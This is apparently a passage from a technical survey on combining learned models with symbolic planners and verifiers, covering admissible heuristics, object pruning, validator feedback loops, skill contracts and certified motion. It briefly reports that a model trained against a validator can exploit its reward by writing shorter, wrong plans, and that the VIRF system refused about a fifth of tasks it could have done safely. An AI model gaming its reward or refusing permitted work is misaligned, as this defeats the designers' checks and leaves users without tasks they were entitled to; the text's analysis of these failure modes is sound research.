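LeanPlan also cannot certify that a task has no solution. Its heuristics return whole numbers, so it uses 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, in place of infinity and discards any state whose estimate reaches that number. The proof shows that a discarded state has no plan with a cost below 2⁴⁰, but one with a cost of 2⁴⁰ or more might exist. So when the search runs out of states, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan.

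Tests give some evidence that the unproved parts of LeanPlan, such as its PDDL parser and Lean's compiler, work correctly. VAL accepted every plan that LeanPlan returned, and whenever several planners solved the same task, their plans had the same cost. These comparisons would expose many errors, but not a misreading of PDDL that all the programs shared.

### Heuristics that cannot overestimate

*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate proof for each domain by giving the model a choice that cannot make the planner overestimate the cost of reaching the goal. The model writes a program that selects patterns, which are small sets of facts from the task. For each pattern, the planner ignores all other facts and computes the lowest cost of reaching the goal in the simplified task. Ignoring facts only removes obstacles,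 so every real plan also works in the simplified task, and the lowest cost there is never higher than in the real task.

Adding the estimates from several patterns can overstate the cost of a plan. In the lift example, a pattern that tracks only the lift and passenger A gives an estimate of 4 (move, board, move, leave), and the matching pattern for B also gives 4. Their sum of 8 is too high because both include the move to floor 3. The planner can avoid this by dividing each action's cost among the patterns. If it counts moves to floor 3 only in A's pattern, B's estimate falls to 3 and the sum is 7, the true cost.

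In this design, a poor heuristic can reduce the number of tasks the planner solves, but it cannot make A* return a plan that is longer than necessary. With the model's patterns, the planner solved 61 of 210 tasks, compared with 75 for the best conventional method. The whole gap came from the lift domain, where the planner solved 4 tasks with the model's patterns and 20 with the conventional method. In the other six domains together, it solved 57 with the model's patterns and 55 with the conventional method. When Phung and colleagues kept the goal facts in the patterns but replaced the rest with random ones, the planner solved only 41 tasks.

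### Learned heuristics with statistical bounds

A neural network can also serve as the heuristic itself, but then neither its construction nor a proof guarantees that it never overestimates. An inadmissible heuristic can look reasonable. For the lift, one might allow four actions for each waiting passenger and two for each passenger aboard. This gives 8 at the start, although 7 actions are enough. Boarding takes one action but lowers the estimate by 2, so the heuristic is also inconsistent. With this heuristic, A* can return the eight-action plan if it chooses the wrong state among those with the same *f*.

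Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, proved a limit on the damage. If *C* is the cost of the plan that A* returns, then

*C* − *C*\* ≤ max (*h*(*s*) − *h*\*(*s*)),

where the maximum is over the states *s* on a cheapest plan. For the lift, the largest overestimate on the seven-action plan is 2. It occurs, for instance, after the first move, when the estimate is 8 and the true cost is 6. The returned plan can therefore be at most two actions too long.

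Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained networks to overestimate as rarely as possible. They used simplified versions of Rubik's Cube, such as one that tracks only the eight corner pieces. For each version, a table already lists the distance from every state to the solution. The network assigns a probability to each possible distance. Training heavily penalises probability on distances above the true one, and more mildly penalises probability on distances far below it.

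The networks overestimated in between 3 in 10 million and 9 in 100,000 states, depending on the table. The corner network had the lowest rate, overestimating in about 26 of 88 million states. It took up 1.89 megabytes instead of the table's 44, and its average estimate was the same as the table's, 8.76. A conventionally compressed table of similar size never overestimated, but its average estimate was only 6.84, which gives the search much less guidance.

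The statistical guarantee bounds the expected overestimate on new tasks by the average overestimate on the training tasks plus a margin. The margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training tasks. The guarantee holds only if the new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks. Because it covers only the average, any single plan can still be longer than necessary.

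For these tables, a program could remove the overestimates by running the finished network on every state and storing the correct distance wherever the network's estimate is too high. The corners would need only about 26 stored corrections. This works only if the network always returns the same number for the same state. It also requires listing every state, which is impossible for most planning domains.

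### Removing objects before the search

Planners usually begin by listing every combination of actions and objects. A task with hundreds of objects can have too many combinations to list, and a better search heuristic doesn't help at this stage. Learned pruning shortens the list by removing objects that the plan probably doesn't need.

*Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) introduced PLOI, a system in which a neural network scores each object between 0 and 1. The planner keeps the objects named in the goal and those that score above a threshold, solves the reduced task, and validates the plan on the original task.

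Omitting an object can cause two kinds of failure. The planner may find no plan, for example when the missing object is the key to a locked door. It may also find an invalid plan, such as one that goes through a missing obstacle, and only validation on the original task reveals the mistake. Removing only actions avoids invalid plans because the remaining actions keep their preconditions.

If PLOI fails, it lowers the threshold and tries again with more objects. Every score is above 0 and the threshold shrinks towards 0, so PLOI eventually includes every object and runs the planner on the original task. PLOI is therefore complete if the planner is, although it may spend a long time on reduced tasks first.

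In *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) used no such fallback when they asked GPT-5 to remove unnecessary objects, actions and predicates from 175 large tasks. In 36 cases, the reduced task could not produce a valid plan for the original. The planner solved 139 tasks after pruning and 161 without it. But the 139 include 10 that it could not solve without pruning, so running it on both versions of each task would have solved 171.

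Pruning can also make plans longer. In Zenotravel, a domain about flying passengers between cities, GPT-5 reduced the number of aircraft in one task from 24 to 11 and fuel levels from 7 to 2. On the Zenotravel tasks that every method solved, average solving time fell from 1,154 to 371 seconds, while average plan cost rose from 457 to 493. In Blocksworld, plan cost fell after pruning because the smaller tasks left the planner more time to improve its first plan.

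### Restoring objects with symbolic rules

*Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Flax, which uses symbolic rules to restore objects that the network wrongly removed. Its test domain is a maze in which a robot has to move boxes out of its way. The robot can push any box but carry only light ones. The cells of the maze also count as objects, so the network can remove them too.

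Flax first spends a small part of its time budget on pruning in the manner of PLOI. If that fails, it works in two steps:

1. It solves an easier version of the whole task, with every light box removed. It then restores every object that appears in the resulting rough plan.
2. It applies a rule that a box and the cell it stands on belong together. If the reduced task contains one of them, Flax adds the other.

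In one example, the network left out a cell that the robot needed to cross. The rough plan passed through that cell, so Flax restored it. The rule then restored the box standing there. Without the box, the reduced task would still have been unsolvable. The planner uses the remaining time on the repaired task, and Flax validates the plan on the original task.

Flax solved 86.6% of the mazes on average, compared with 71.6% for PLOI and 57.8% for the planner working on the full task. Flax's advantage over the full-task planner depends on the mix of mazes. Du and colleagues sorted the mazes into difficulty levels by how long they took to solve. The full-task planner solved none at the hardest level within the time limit, but it solved all of the easiest small mazes, while Flax solved 95.9% of them.

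The rules make losing a solution less likely but do not rule it out. Flax's last step plans on the repaired task, and Du and colleagues do not describe going back to the full task if that fails. If an essential object is still missing, Flax will fail even with unlimited time. Adding PLOI's fallback would make Flax complete, but it would rarely help on the hardest mazes, because the planner cannot solve the full task within the time limit either.

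The planner may run out of time on a reduced task because an object is missing or because too many unnecessary ones remain, and the timeout alone is not enough to tell which. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (Du, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents iFlax, a successor to Flax that responds to a timeout by trying three remedies in parallel. The first adds the objects from a rough plan to the current set, as Flax does. The second discards the current set and rebuilds it from the rough plan. The third returns to the previous, smaller set and adds objects one at a time.

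iFlax also trains its network differently. PLOI and Flax learn from plans for full tasks, so their networks never encounter the reduced tasks that their own mistakes create. iFlax learns from plans that it finds in those reduced tasks.

Together, the two changes lowered the average failure rate on the mazes from 14.0% to 2.8%. Rebuilding the set rescued 2,601 attempts after the first search had stalled, while adding missing objects rescued 227, so surplus objects were apparently the more common problem. iFlax still failed on 35.3% of tasks in a harder version of Sokoban, where the robot can push boxes but not pull them.

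## Repairing plans with a validator's feedback

If the model writes the plan instead of guiding a planner, the system can use the same kind of repair loop as for programs, with a plan validator in place of the program verifier. The validator reports the first unmet precondition or unsafe state, or a goal the plan fails to reach, and the model uses this report in its next attempt.

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) recommended having an external validator both prompt the model with feedback and certify the final plan. Only the certification makes the loop sound, because a plan that passes a sound validator is valid even if the feedback was useless or misleading.

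Feedback only changes how often the loop finds a plan. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of passing, five attempts produce a valid plan 67% of the time. Feedback that doubled the chance per attempt to 40% would raise this to 92%, but the plans returned would be no more trustworthy.

### What the feedback should contain

The table shows three kinds of feedback on the six-action lift plan, in which B tries to leave the lift without having boarded.

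| Feedback | Message to the model |
|---|---|
| Bare rejection | The plan is invalid. |
| Located error | Step 6, "B leaves", failed because B is not aboard. |
| Causal explanation | Step 6 failed because B is not aboard. No earlier step lets B board, and B is still waiting at floor 2. |

A model that is given only the error and its location might insert "B boards" just before step 6. The lift is at floor 3 by then, so the new plan would fail too. The explanation makes it easier to see that the missing action belongs at the earlier stop on floor 2.

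Experimental results are mixed on how much the content of the feedback matters. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly and Valmeekam, 2024) found that a sound external verifier greatly improved GPT-4's results, but that merely prompting the model again after a rejection kept most of the benefit.

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), the content of the feedback made a large difference. Two small models from 2024 had four attempts at each of 50 short text-adventure games. The larger model solved 14 games when the feedback only identified which command had failed. Also quoting the failed command raised this to 18, and listing up to 12 commands that were possible at that point raised it to 36. The games needed very few steps, so the list probably often contained the right command. For step 6 of the lift plan, the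 list would contain only moves to floors 0, 1 and 2.

Repairs are more likely to go wrong on harder problems. In *Seeing Is Not Planning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models add track to a railway board so that every car reaches the engine in the right order. A simulator ran each layout and showed the model images of any failure. In 175 of 417 cases, GPT-6.1 Terra's first revision removed the fault it had been shown, but only 43 of those revisions solved the puzzle. The other 132 failed somewhere else. With an equal budget of 40,000 tokens, revising with feedback did no better than starting afresh each time.

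Stronger models repaired more of their failures. On the 200 hardest puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol eventually solved 41.7% of those it had failed at first, while seven of the nine models solved at most 7.7% of theirs. Before relying on feedback, a designer should therefore check whether it solves more problems than fresh attempts at the same cost.

### VIRF and causal explanations

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents VIRF, a system that checks a household robot's plans against 114 logical axioms. One axiom classifies a running microwave with a metal object inside as unsafe. A language model drafted 92 of the axioms from safety documents, and human experts reviewed them.

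Suppose the robot has to heat some soup, and the model plans to put the pot in the microwave and switch it on. The validator applies each action to a copy of the scene, and a logical reasoner derives what follows. The scene description doesn't need to include the fact that the pot is metal, because the reasoner can infer it from another axiom that all pots are metal. Once the microwave is on, the reasoner classifies it as unsafe. The model then receives a report with the failed step, the broken rule, the facts that broke it and a suggested correction. In the published example, the model changes the plan so that the robot pours the soup into a glass bowl and heats that.

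VIRF also treats any fact missing from the description as unknown, whereas a PDDL validator treats it as false. VIRF can ask the user about such facts, for example what an unlabelled spray bottle contains.

Wu and colleagues tested several versions on 210 simulated kitchen tasks, with Gemini 2.5 writing the plans.

| System | Hazardous plans | Tasks completed | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
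| One attempt, no check | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| One attempt, all rules in the prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| VIRF with bare rejection | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| VIRF with the full report | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

Rejecting plans without explanation was enough to eliminate the hazardous ones. The validator's full report let the robot complete more tasks, after an average of 1.1 rounds of correction. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the causal explanation, because the report also located the error and suggested a correction.

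The 0% is a measured rate that depends on the rules. With only the rules drawn from documents, 11.0% of plans were hazardous, almost as many as with no check. With all the rules and a weaker model, Qwen-72B, 1.3% were still hazardous, so the full set evidently missed some dangers too. The validator also worked from scene descriptions that people had checked by hand, whereas VIRF's own vision system scored only 76.3% for accuracy in a separate test. The published procedure checks preconditions and safety rules but not the goal, so a plan can pass without achieving its goal, such as heating the soup.

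### Checking the plan while the model is still reasoning

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, sometimes find a valid plan and then abandon it. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 tasks from the lift domain. The model failed 32 of them, and in 27 of those its reasoning had contained a valid plan.

SafeInferCom, published in October 2026, checks plans during the reasoning. It pauses the model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. On a side branch, the model writes out the plan it has so far, and VAL checks it. The next step depends on the result:

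- If the plan is valid, the system stops the model and returns that plan.
- If every action can be executed but the plan does not reach the goal, the model continues undisturbed.
- If an action breaks a rule, the system inserts VAL's diagnosis into the reasoning.
- If the same violation appears at three checks in a row, the system tells the model to reconsider its whole strategy.

The written-out plan does not always match the reasoning; it agreed with human annotations at 87.5% of 128 checkpoints. But a mismatch cannot make the result invalid, because the system returns the written-out plan that VAL checked.

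The table gives the percentage of 500 tasks solved by models of three sizes.

| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| Feedback after each complete attempt | 13.6 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| Both together | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

Using both worked best and took fewer tokens than using only feedback after complete attempts. But Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 500 tasks. SafeInferCom makes more sense where a validator exists and a ready-made planner does not. One example is the household simulator VirtualHome, where it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20% to 59%.

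### Training a model against the validator

A validator can also supply the reward in training. In *SLoSa* (October 2026), Xu, Fan and colleagues trained small models this way to run on a robot's own computer. The tasks include safety constraints, such as tightening one nut before another. The researchers kept a training problem only if the constraint ruled out the plan a planner had found without it and another plan satisfied it. Without the first condition, a model could do well while ignoring the constraints.

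The model first learns from validated plans, then writes its own and receives a reward for each. A valid plan earns 1 and an unreadable one −1. The reward for any other plan depends on the failure:

- an unmet precondition earns between −0.9 and −0.7;
- a broken safety constraint earns between −0.6 and −0.4;
- a missed goal earns between −0.3 and −0.1.

The position within the range depends on progress. Let *d*₀ be the length of the shortest plan from the initial state, and *d*₁ the length of the shortest plan from the state where the model's plan failed. For a range from *ℓ* to *h*, the reward is essentially

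*r* = *ℓ* + (*h* − *ℓ*)(*φ* + 1)/2, where *φ* = (*d*₀ − *d*₁)/(*d*₀ + *d*₁).

In the lift example, *d*₀ is 7. When the six-action plan fails, A has arrived and B is still waiting at floor 2, so four more actions would finish the task. Progress is therefore 3/11, and the reward is about −0.77, compared with −0.8 for a plan that fails at its first action.

After training, between 70.5% and 76.0% of the models' first plans were valid, depending on the model. Training makes valid plans more likely, but it does not rule out any output, and the validator did not check plans for the tasks the robot will face later. The guarantee holds only if the validator also checks each plan before the robot executes it. In a test with a robot arm, the validator rejected 11 of 30 plans from the trained model, and the arm did not execute them.

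In an earlier system from the same group, checking blocked invalid plans and training greatly increased the number of tasks solved. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote valid plans for 191 of 200 test tasks. Without a check, a robot would have received invalid plans for the other nine. With a check and repeated attempts, the system found valid plans for 195 tasks and returned nothing for the other five. The untrained model solved only 25% of the tasks in the same loop.

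The reward must be designed carefully, because a model can learn to exploit it. Fan and colleagues measured progress partly by the number of actions a plan completed before its first violation. They divided that number by the length of a known solution, because dividing by the length of the model's own plan would have rewarded it for writing shorter, probably wrong plans.

### Having a planner repair the model's plan

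A conventional planner can instead repair the plan that the model wrote. In *R-PlanGPT* (Tummolo, Chiari and colleagues, 2025), a small language model writes the plan and the validator VAL finds the first violation. The system then gives the actions before that violation to the conventional planner LPG as a starting point.

The first five actions of the six-action lift plan are valid, and they leave B at floor 2. If the planner kept all five, it would add four more to fetch B. The repaired nine-action plan would be valid but longer than the eight-action plan the model was meant to improve. In other domains, a valid beginning can lead to a dead end, for example if a worker has walked past the last spanner and cannot go back. The planner must therefore be free to discard the model's actions.

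Tummolo and colleagues scored plans by how close their cost came to the best known cost, with zero for an unsolved task. Over eight domains, LPG given the neural plan scored 175.00, compared with 172.95 for LPG alone and 147.07 for the model alone. The combination beat LPG alone in three domains and scored slightly lower in the other five.

### Replacing the validator with a classifier

A validator needs a formal version of every rule, and often no such version exists. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) replaced the validator with a learned classifier that accepts rules in ordinary language.

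In RepV, a language model first judges whether a plan follows the rule and explains why. A small neural network, trained on 400 plans for which a model checker supplied the right answers, then predicts whether that judgement is correct. If the network predicts that the judgement is wrong, RepV reverses it. In RepV, "safe" means that the language model judged the plan correctly, even if the plan breaks the rule.

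In one example, the language model classified a driving plan as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". RepV estimated a 97.1% probability that this was a mistake and accepted the plan, and a model checker confirmed that the plan followed the rule. RepV was right at least 95% of the time in the driving settings it was trained for and at least 90% of the time for a legged robot and a drone.

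The network places each judgement at a point in a ten-dimensional space, where correct and incorrect judgements form two clusters. To calculate the probability, RepV takes the new point's distance *d* from the nearest cluster's centre and looks at known examples within that distance. The probability is the share of them that belong to the cluster:

Pr(example belongs to the cluster | its distance from the centre ≤ *d*).

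This average can overstate the chance that a point at the edge belongs to the cluster. Suppose 200 examples lie within distance *d* and 190 of them belong to the cluster, so RepV reports 95%. If the nearest 180 all belong and the farthest 20 are split evenly, the chance for a new point at distance *d* is closer to 50%.

The calculation also assumes that new plans and rules resemble the known examples. A model's learned judgement can get worse when the task changes slightly. *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier* (Shao, You and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models evaluated their own partial solutions to a number puzzle. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 solved over 80% of the puzzles when the target was 24, as in a well-known game, but only about 60% when it was 28 or 30.

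### When repair never succeeds

Some repairs never succeed. Xu and colleagues describe models that repeat one mistake until their budget runs out, such as moving a block before clearing the block on top of it. The system therefore needs a limit on attempts and a procedure for what to do after reaching it, since repeated failure does not show that the task is impossible.

If the model was trying to improve a valid symbolic plan, the system can fall back on the original, as the loop for proofs keeps the last version that passed. But the original is valid only from the state for which the planner made it. If the lift has moved since then, the validator has to replay the plan from the current state before the system uses it.

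If there is no valid plan to return to, a conventional planner can search for one, though it may run out of time. Fan and colleagues tested two planners and GPT-5.2 on 48 difficult problems in each of two domains, with a limit of 300 seconds. Fast Downward solved 13 problems in the first domain and 7 in the second, and OPTIC solved 22 and 31. GPT-5.2 solved all 96, in about 102 seconds each. But on the SafeInferCom tasks, the planner solved every task and the models did not. A system can run a planner and a model at the same time and use the first plan that passes the validator.

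The last option is to stop. VIRF rejects the task if the attempts run out or the model finds no safe plan. Before execution begins, rejecting a task only leaves it undone, although VIRF also refused a fifth of the tasks it could have done safely. Once a robot is moving, stopping can itself be dangerous, for example if the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil. The designer therefore has to decide in advance where the robot can safely stop, and keep a validated plan for getting there.

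## Turning symbolic plan steps into robot motion

A validator can confirm that a robot may pick up a cup at step 3 of a plan, but it doesn't determine how the arm should move. In many systems the motion comes from a learned skill, which is a controller, usually a neural network trained on demonstrations, that turns the robot's observations into motor commands until the step is done. The validator's proof applies to the robot only if each skill does what its symbolic step specifies.

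### The contract between a step and its skill

Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, call this condition a contract. Let α(*x*) be the set of symbolic facts that hold in the physical state *x*, such as "the hand is empty". Suppose a step has the preconditions *P*, adds the facts *E*⁺ and removes the facts *E*⁻. Its skill honours the contract if, from every state *x* where *P* ⊆ α(*x*), it ends in a state *x*′ where

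α(*x*′) = (α(*x*) without *E*⁻) ∪ *E*⁺.

If every skill honours its contract, the physical state matches the planner's symbolic state after each step, so the robot reaches the goal.

A single broken contract can invalidate the plan's guarantee. Suppose the plan is to pick up a cup, put it on a tray and carry the tray to a table, but the fingers close just beside the cup. In the planner's symbolic state the robot now holds the cup, but its hand is empty. The precondition of the second step is false, so that skill's contract doesn't apply, and the robot may deliver an empty tray. The proof that the plan reaches the goal is still correct, but it describes states that the robot is no longer in. The equation also rules out side effects, so a skill that picks up the cup but knocks over a jug breaks its contract, and a later step that needs the jug may fail.

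Some contracts cannot be met because the symbols leave out physical details. In one of Silver and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot presses buttons with its gripper or with a stick. No symbol records which buttons are within reach, so the planner may propose pressing a distant button with the gripper. "Holding the stick" is also true wherever the robot grips it, but pressing distant buttons requires a lower grip. A skill can therefore achieve its specified effect and still leave the robot in a position from which the next skill cannot succeed.

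Silver and colleagues handle this by simulating each skill before the robot moves. Their planner samples a physical target for the skill, such as a particular grip. If the simulation fails, it tries other targets, and eventually other symbolic plans. This relies on their assumption that the world is deterministic and the simulator is exact. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) instead picks the symbolic plan that most resembles the demonstrations. That may be a sensible guess, but it does not check whether the robot can carry out the plan.

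### How small failure rates compound

Learned skills usually honour their contracts only with some probability. If each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the others, they all succeed with probability

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

For fifty steps the figure is 0.36. A ten-step plan works 99% of the time only if each step succeeds about 99.9% of the time.

Step failures are not independent when they share a cause. Suppose a camera is out of alignment on 2% of days, every step fails on those days, and nothing else ever goes wrong. A ten-step plan then succeeds on 98% of days. If each of the ten steps fails in at most 2% of runs, the plan succeeds in at least 80% of runs, however the failures are related.

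Independence also fails when one step affects the next, and this is more worrying. Developers often test a skill from tidy starting positions, but within a plan it starts wherever the previous skill stopped. The plan's success rate is therefore the product of each step's success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded. If that rate is 98% for the first step but only 90% for each of the other nine, because they start from untidy positions, the plan succeeds 0.98 × 0.90⁹ ≈ 38% of the time.

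A planner can account for some of these dependencies by choosing the details of all the steps together. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tests a method that maximises the product of learned success estimates over plans of 4 to 10 skills, such as pulling an object closer with a hook. The easiest grip on the hook might make the later pull impossible, but a planner that evaluates both steps together can choose another grip.

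Experiments on a physical robot arm show how far performance can fall over a long task. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned policies, Cosmos Policy and π₀.₅, on the four-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 15 moves. Both made 100% progress on single moves, but on the full puzzle Cosmos Policy made 76% and π₀.₅ made 23%, although their training data included complete solutions. Short tests can easily miss this problem, because a skill with a 98% success rate would pass 18 trials in a row about 70% of the time.

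Xu and colleagues' own system averaged 99.6% progress on the full puzzle. It plans only through intermediate states that its controller should be able to reach from the previous state, and the controller uses camera feedback to correct deviations. The idea comes from older robotics work that chains controllers so that each ends inside the region from which the next works. Older methods could prove where those regions lie, but Xu and colleagues estimate them with a learned model, so their result is measured performance rather than a guarantee.

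A robot can also check that a step had its expected effect before starting the next one. *NS-VLA* (2026) tracks the current step of a plan and uses preconditions to decide when to move on. In 100 trials on a real arm, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for another learned policy, though the two systems differ in other ways. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes skills that learn to predict their own symbolic effects, so a planner can replan when the predictions change. But a network that checks these conditions can be wrong. If it wrongly detects a cup in the robot's hand, the robot will continue with the plan.

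### A bound on accumulated error

In *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer*, Baheri and Alm (2025) try to mathematically bound the error that arises when a neural network carries out a symbolic plan. Each step from the symbolic planner becomes a subgoal for a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from recent states and actions. The network acts until the step's effects hold or a failure makes the system replan.

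Their first theorem concerns value, the total reward a policy expects to collect, with each later reward discounted by a further factor γ. If *V* is the system's value and *V*\* the best possible, then

|*V* − *V*\*| ≤ (ε + *K*δ)/(1 − γ) + *K*η/(1 − γ)².

*K* is the number of symbolic steps. ε is how far the symbolic plan is from the best one, δ is the largest error in the planner's cost for a step, and η is the largest error the network adds when carrying out a step.

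The bound is often too loose to be informative. In one of Baheri and Alm's test environments, each action has a penalty of 0.1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, every policy's value lies between −1 and 1, so two policies' values can differ by at most 2. But with a perfect symbolic plan of ten steps and η = 0.02, a fifth of the penalty for one action, the theorem allows a difference of 20. The theorem also assumes η is known, although finding a reliable η for a neural network is the hard part. Even a tight bound on value would not directly give the probability that the plan succeeds.

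The second theorem treats the errors as random. If the error at step *i* has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and never differs from its mean by more than *M*, then with probability at least 1 − *p* the total error is at most

Σμᵢ + √(2 log(1/*p*) Σσᵢ²) + (*M*/3) log(1/*p*).

The proof requires the errors to be independent, but this is not among the theorem's stated assumptions. If ten independent errors each have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2 millimetres. If a misaligned camera causes the same error every time, the standard deviation of the sum is 10 millimetres.

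Baheri and Alm tested the system only in simulated grid worlds, where moves sometimes fail. In tasks with several keys, doors and items to collect, a decision transformer without a symbolic planner had a success rate at or near zero in every setting. The combined system had moderate success, and Baheri and Alm attribute its failures mainly to local errors compounding over long plans. The theorems do not establish how often the combined system will succeed.

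### A learned model as the verifier

Another approach is to predict the physical result of a symbolic plan and reject the plan if the predicted result does not reach the goal. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) do this without the exact simulator that Silver and colleagues use. They train two networks on 160,000 random interactions between a simulated robot arm and blocks. One network produces symbols and rules for a planner, and the other predicts how far each action moves each block.

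The system works in three stages:

1. A conventional planner proposes symbolic plans.
2. The prediction network works through each plan, action by action. The system accepts the first plan whose predicted final state is within 7 centimetres of the goal.
3. If no plan passes, the system searches for one directly in the space of block positions, using the same prediction network.

In tests with two to four blocks, 94.2% of the symbolic plans that the verifier accepted succeeded, and 90.9% of those it rejected failed. The verifier is useful but not sound, because some of the plans it accepts fail. The 7-centimetre threshold is a compromise, since a looser one accepted too many bad plans with few blocks and a tighter one worked poorly with more blocks.

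In the third stage, no independent model checks the result, so the search can exploit the network's mistakes. Prediction errors also accumulate over longer plans. The whole system's success rate fell from 82% on problems generated with two actions to 60% on those with five. Observing the blocks after an action and replanning raised these rates to 91% and 72%, because each new prediction started from their real positions.

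The symbolic stage mainly saves time. It solved about 60% of the problems, in 0.006 seconds on average, while direct search took 0.93 seconds on the same problems. All of these results come from simulation.

### Enclosing every trajectory

In September 2025, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, presented a method that can prove a neural motion plan safe under stated assumptions. A generative motion planner is a network that produces a path, for example from an image and a written instruction. Such networks can have millions of parameters, whereas the tools that prove bounds on a network's behaviour in a control loop handle only a few hundred neurons. Nath and colleagues therefore verify a much smaller network that follows the path. They call this certified local stabilisation:

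1. The large network produces a path, which then stays fixed.
2. A small controller, typically with two layers of eight neurons, compares the robot's state with the next points on the path and steers towards them.
3. A verification tool computes a box for each time step that contains every state the robot could be in, for every allowed starting state and every allowed sequence of disturbances.
4. A program checks that no box touches an obstacle and that the last box lies inside the goal region.

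A one-dimensional example shows why the controller matters. Suppose a robot starts within 10 centimetres of its path, and disturbances push it by up to 1 centimetre per step. If the controller halves the error at each step, the largest possible error *b* follows

*b*ₖ₊₁ = 0.5*b*ₖ + 1.

The controller shrinks the error from 10 centimetres to 6, 4 and 3, and the error approaches 2. A path that stays more than 10 centimetres from every obstacle is therefore safe. Without the controller, the error could grow to 110 centimetres after 100 steps.

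The method is sound if its assumptions hold, but incomplete, because the boxes may be larger than necessary. With large networks the boxes become useless. For a planner with 756 neurons, they grew without limit although the simulated trajectories stayed close together. Random simulation, by contrast, can miss unsafe paths. In one test, the box method immediately rejected a path that hit an obstacle in only seven of a million simulated runs. A developer who ran a thousand simulations would almost certainly have seen no collision.

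If the last box lies inside the set of starting states for another certified path, the two certificates combine, so the robot can follow one path after the other. The combined guarantee doesn't require multiplying failure probabilities.

### Computing time and assumptions

The table gives the computing times on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. Each result covers 100 time steps, which is 10 seconds of motion for the ground robot and 5 seconds for the quadcopters.

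| Simulated system | Model of its motion | Time to compute the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | Equations | 101 s |
| Ground robot | Learned network | 52 s |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane | Equations | 123 s |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane | Learned network | 60 s |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions | Equations | 2,153 s |

In the last case, certifying five seconds of flight took 36 minutes. The two results for the planar quadcopter are hard to compare because the test with the learned model allowed a starting area only a third as wide and disturbances only 1/25 as large.

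These times are too long for planning while the robot is moving, so Nath and colleagues certify a library of paths in advance. When the large network generates a new path, the robot instead follows the most similar certified one. If the obstacles change, checking the stored boxes against the new layout takes about 0.12 seconds.

The proof assumes a correct model of the robot's motion, correct obstacle positions, a known limit on disturbances and a known set of starting states. If the model is a learned network, the proof covers the real robot only if the disturbance limit is large enough to include the network's errors. The model advances in steps of 0.05 or 0.1 seconds, and the proof covers the states at those steps but not the motion between them.

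In simulation, a planar quadcopter followed 126 paths from one planner without feedback and stayed safe on 78.5% of them. When the small controller tracked the paths, the quadcopter stayed safe on 94.4%. For paths that a vision-language model drew for a ground robot, only 16% of 50 tracked runs were safe. Nath and colleagues certified 100% safety for the same starting regions, but only for the paths that passed the check.

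There is much less evidence from hardware. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew two paths for a wheeled robot from a picture of the scene, and the robot stayed inside the computed boxes on both. The quadcopters flew only in simulation.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, May 2026) presents a faster method, which trains the networks to keep the enclosures small and computes many enclosures at once. For six linked quadcopters with 72 state variables, it took 0.2 seconds to enclose 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each. The method can also enclose the motion between time steps. On a real Kuka arm that pushed a T-shaped object, the planner updated its plan about ten times a second, but Shen and Chou report no success rate.

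When a plan's enclosure violates a safety condition, that planner lowers the plan's score but doesn't reject it, so it can still choose that plan. Shen and Chou also report that long horizons remain difficult. In their longest quadcopter test with a neural controller, 42% of the enclosures became infinite, and dividing the starting region into eight parts reduced this to 24%. Motion with frequent contact is another unsolved problem, because forces change abruptly when objects touch. For a step such as "pick up the cup", it is therefore easier to prove that the arm will reach the cup safely than to prove that the fingers will hold it.

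## Filtering a learned controller's actions at run time

Certified paths have to be chosen in advance, but a robot that works near people also has to respond to unexpected events. A program can check each action just before the robot carries it out. The check needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, but not of the policy, the learned controller that proposes the actions, so the policy can be a network of any size.

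Training alone rarely provides a guarantee. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees for each family of methods, and gives "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error without a model of the system.

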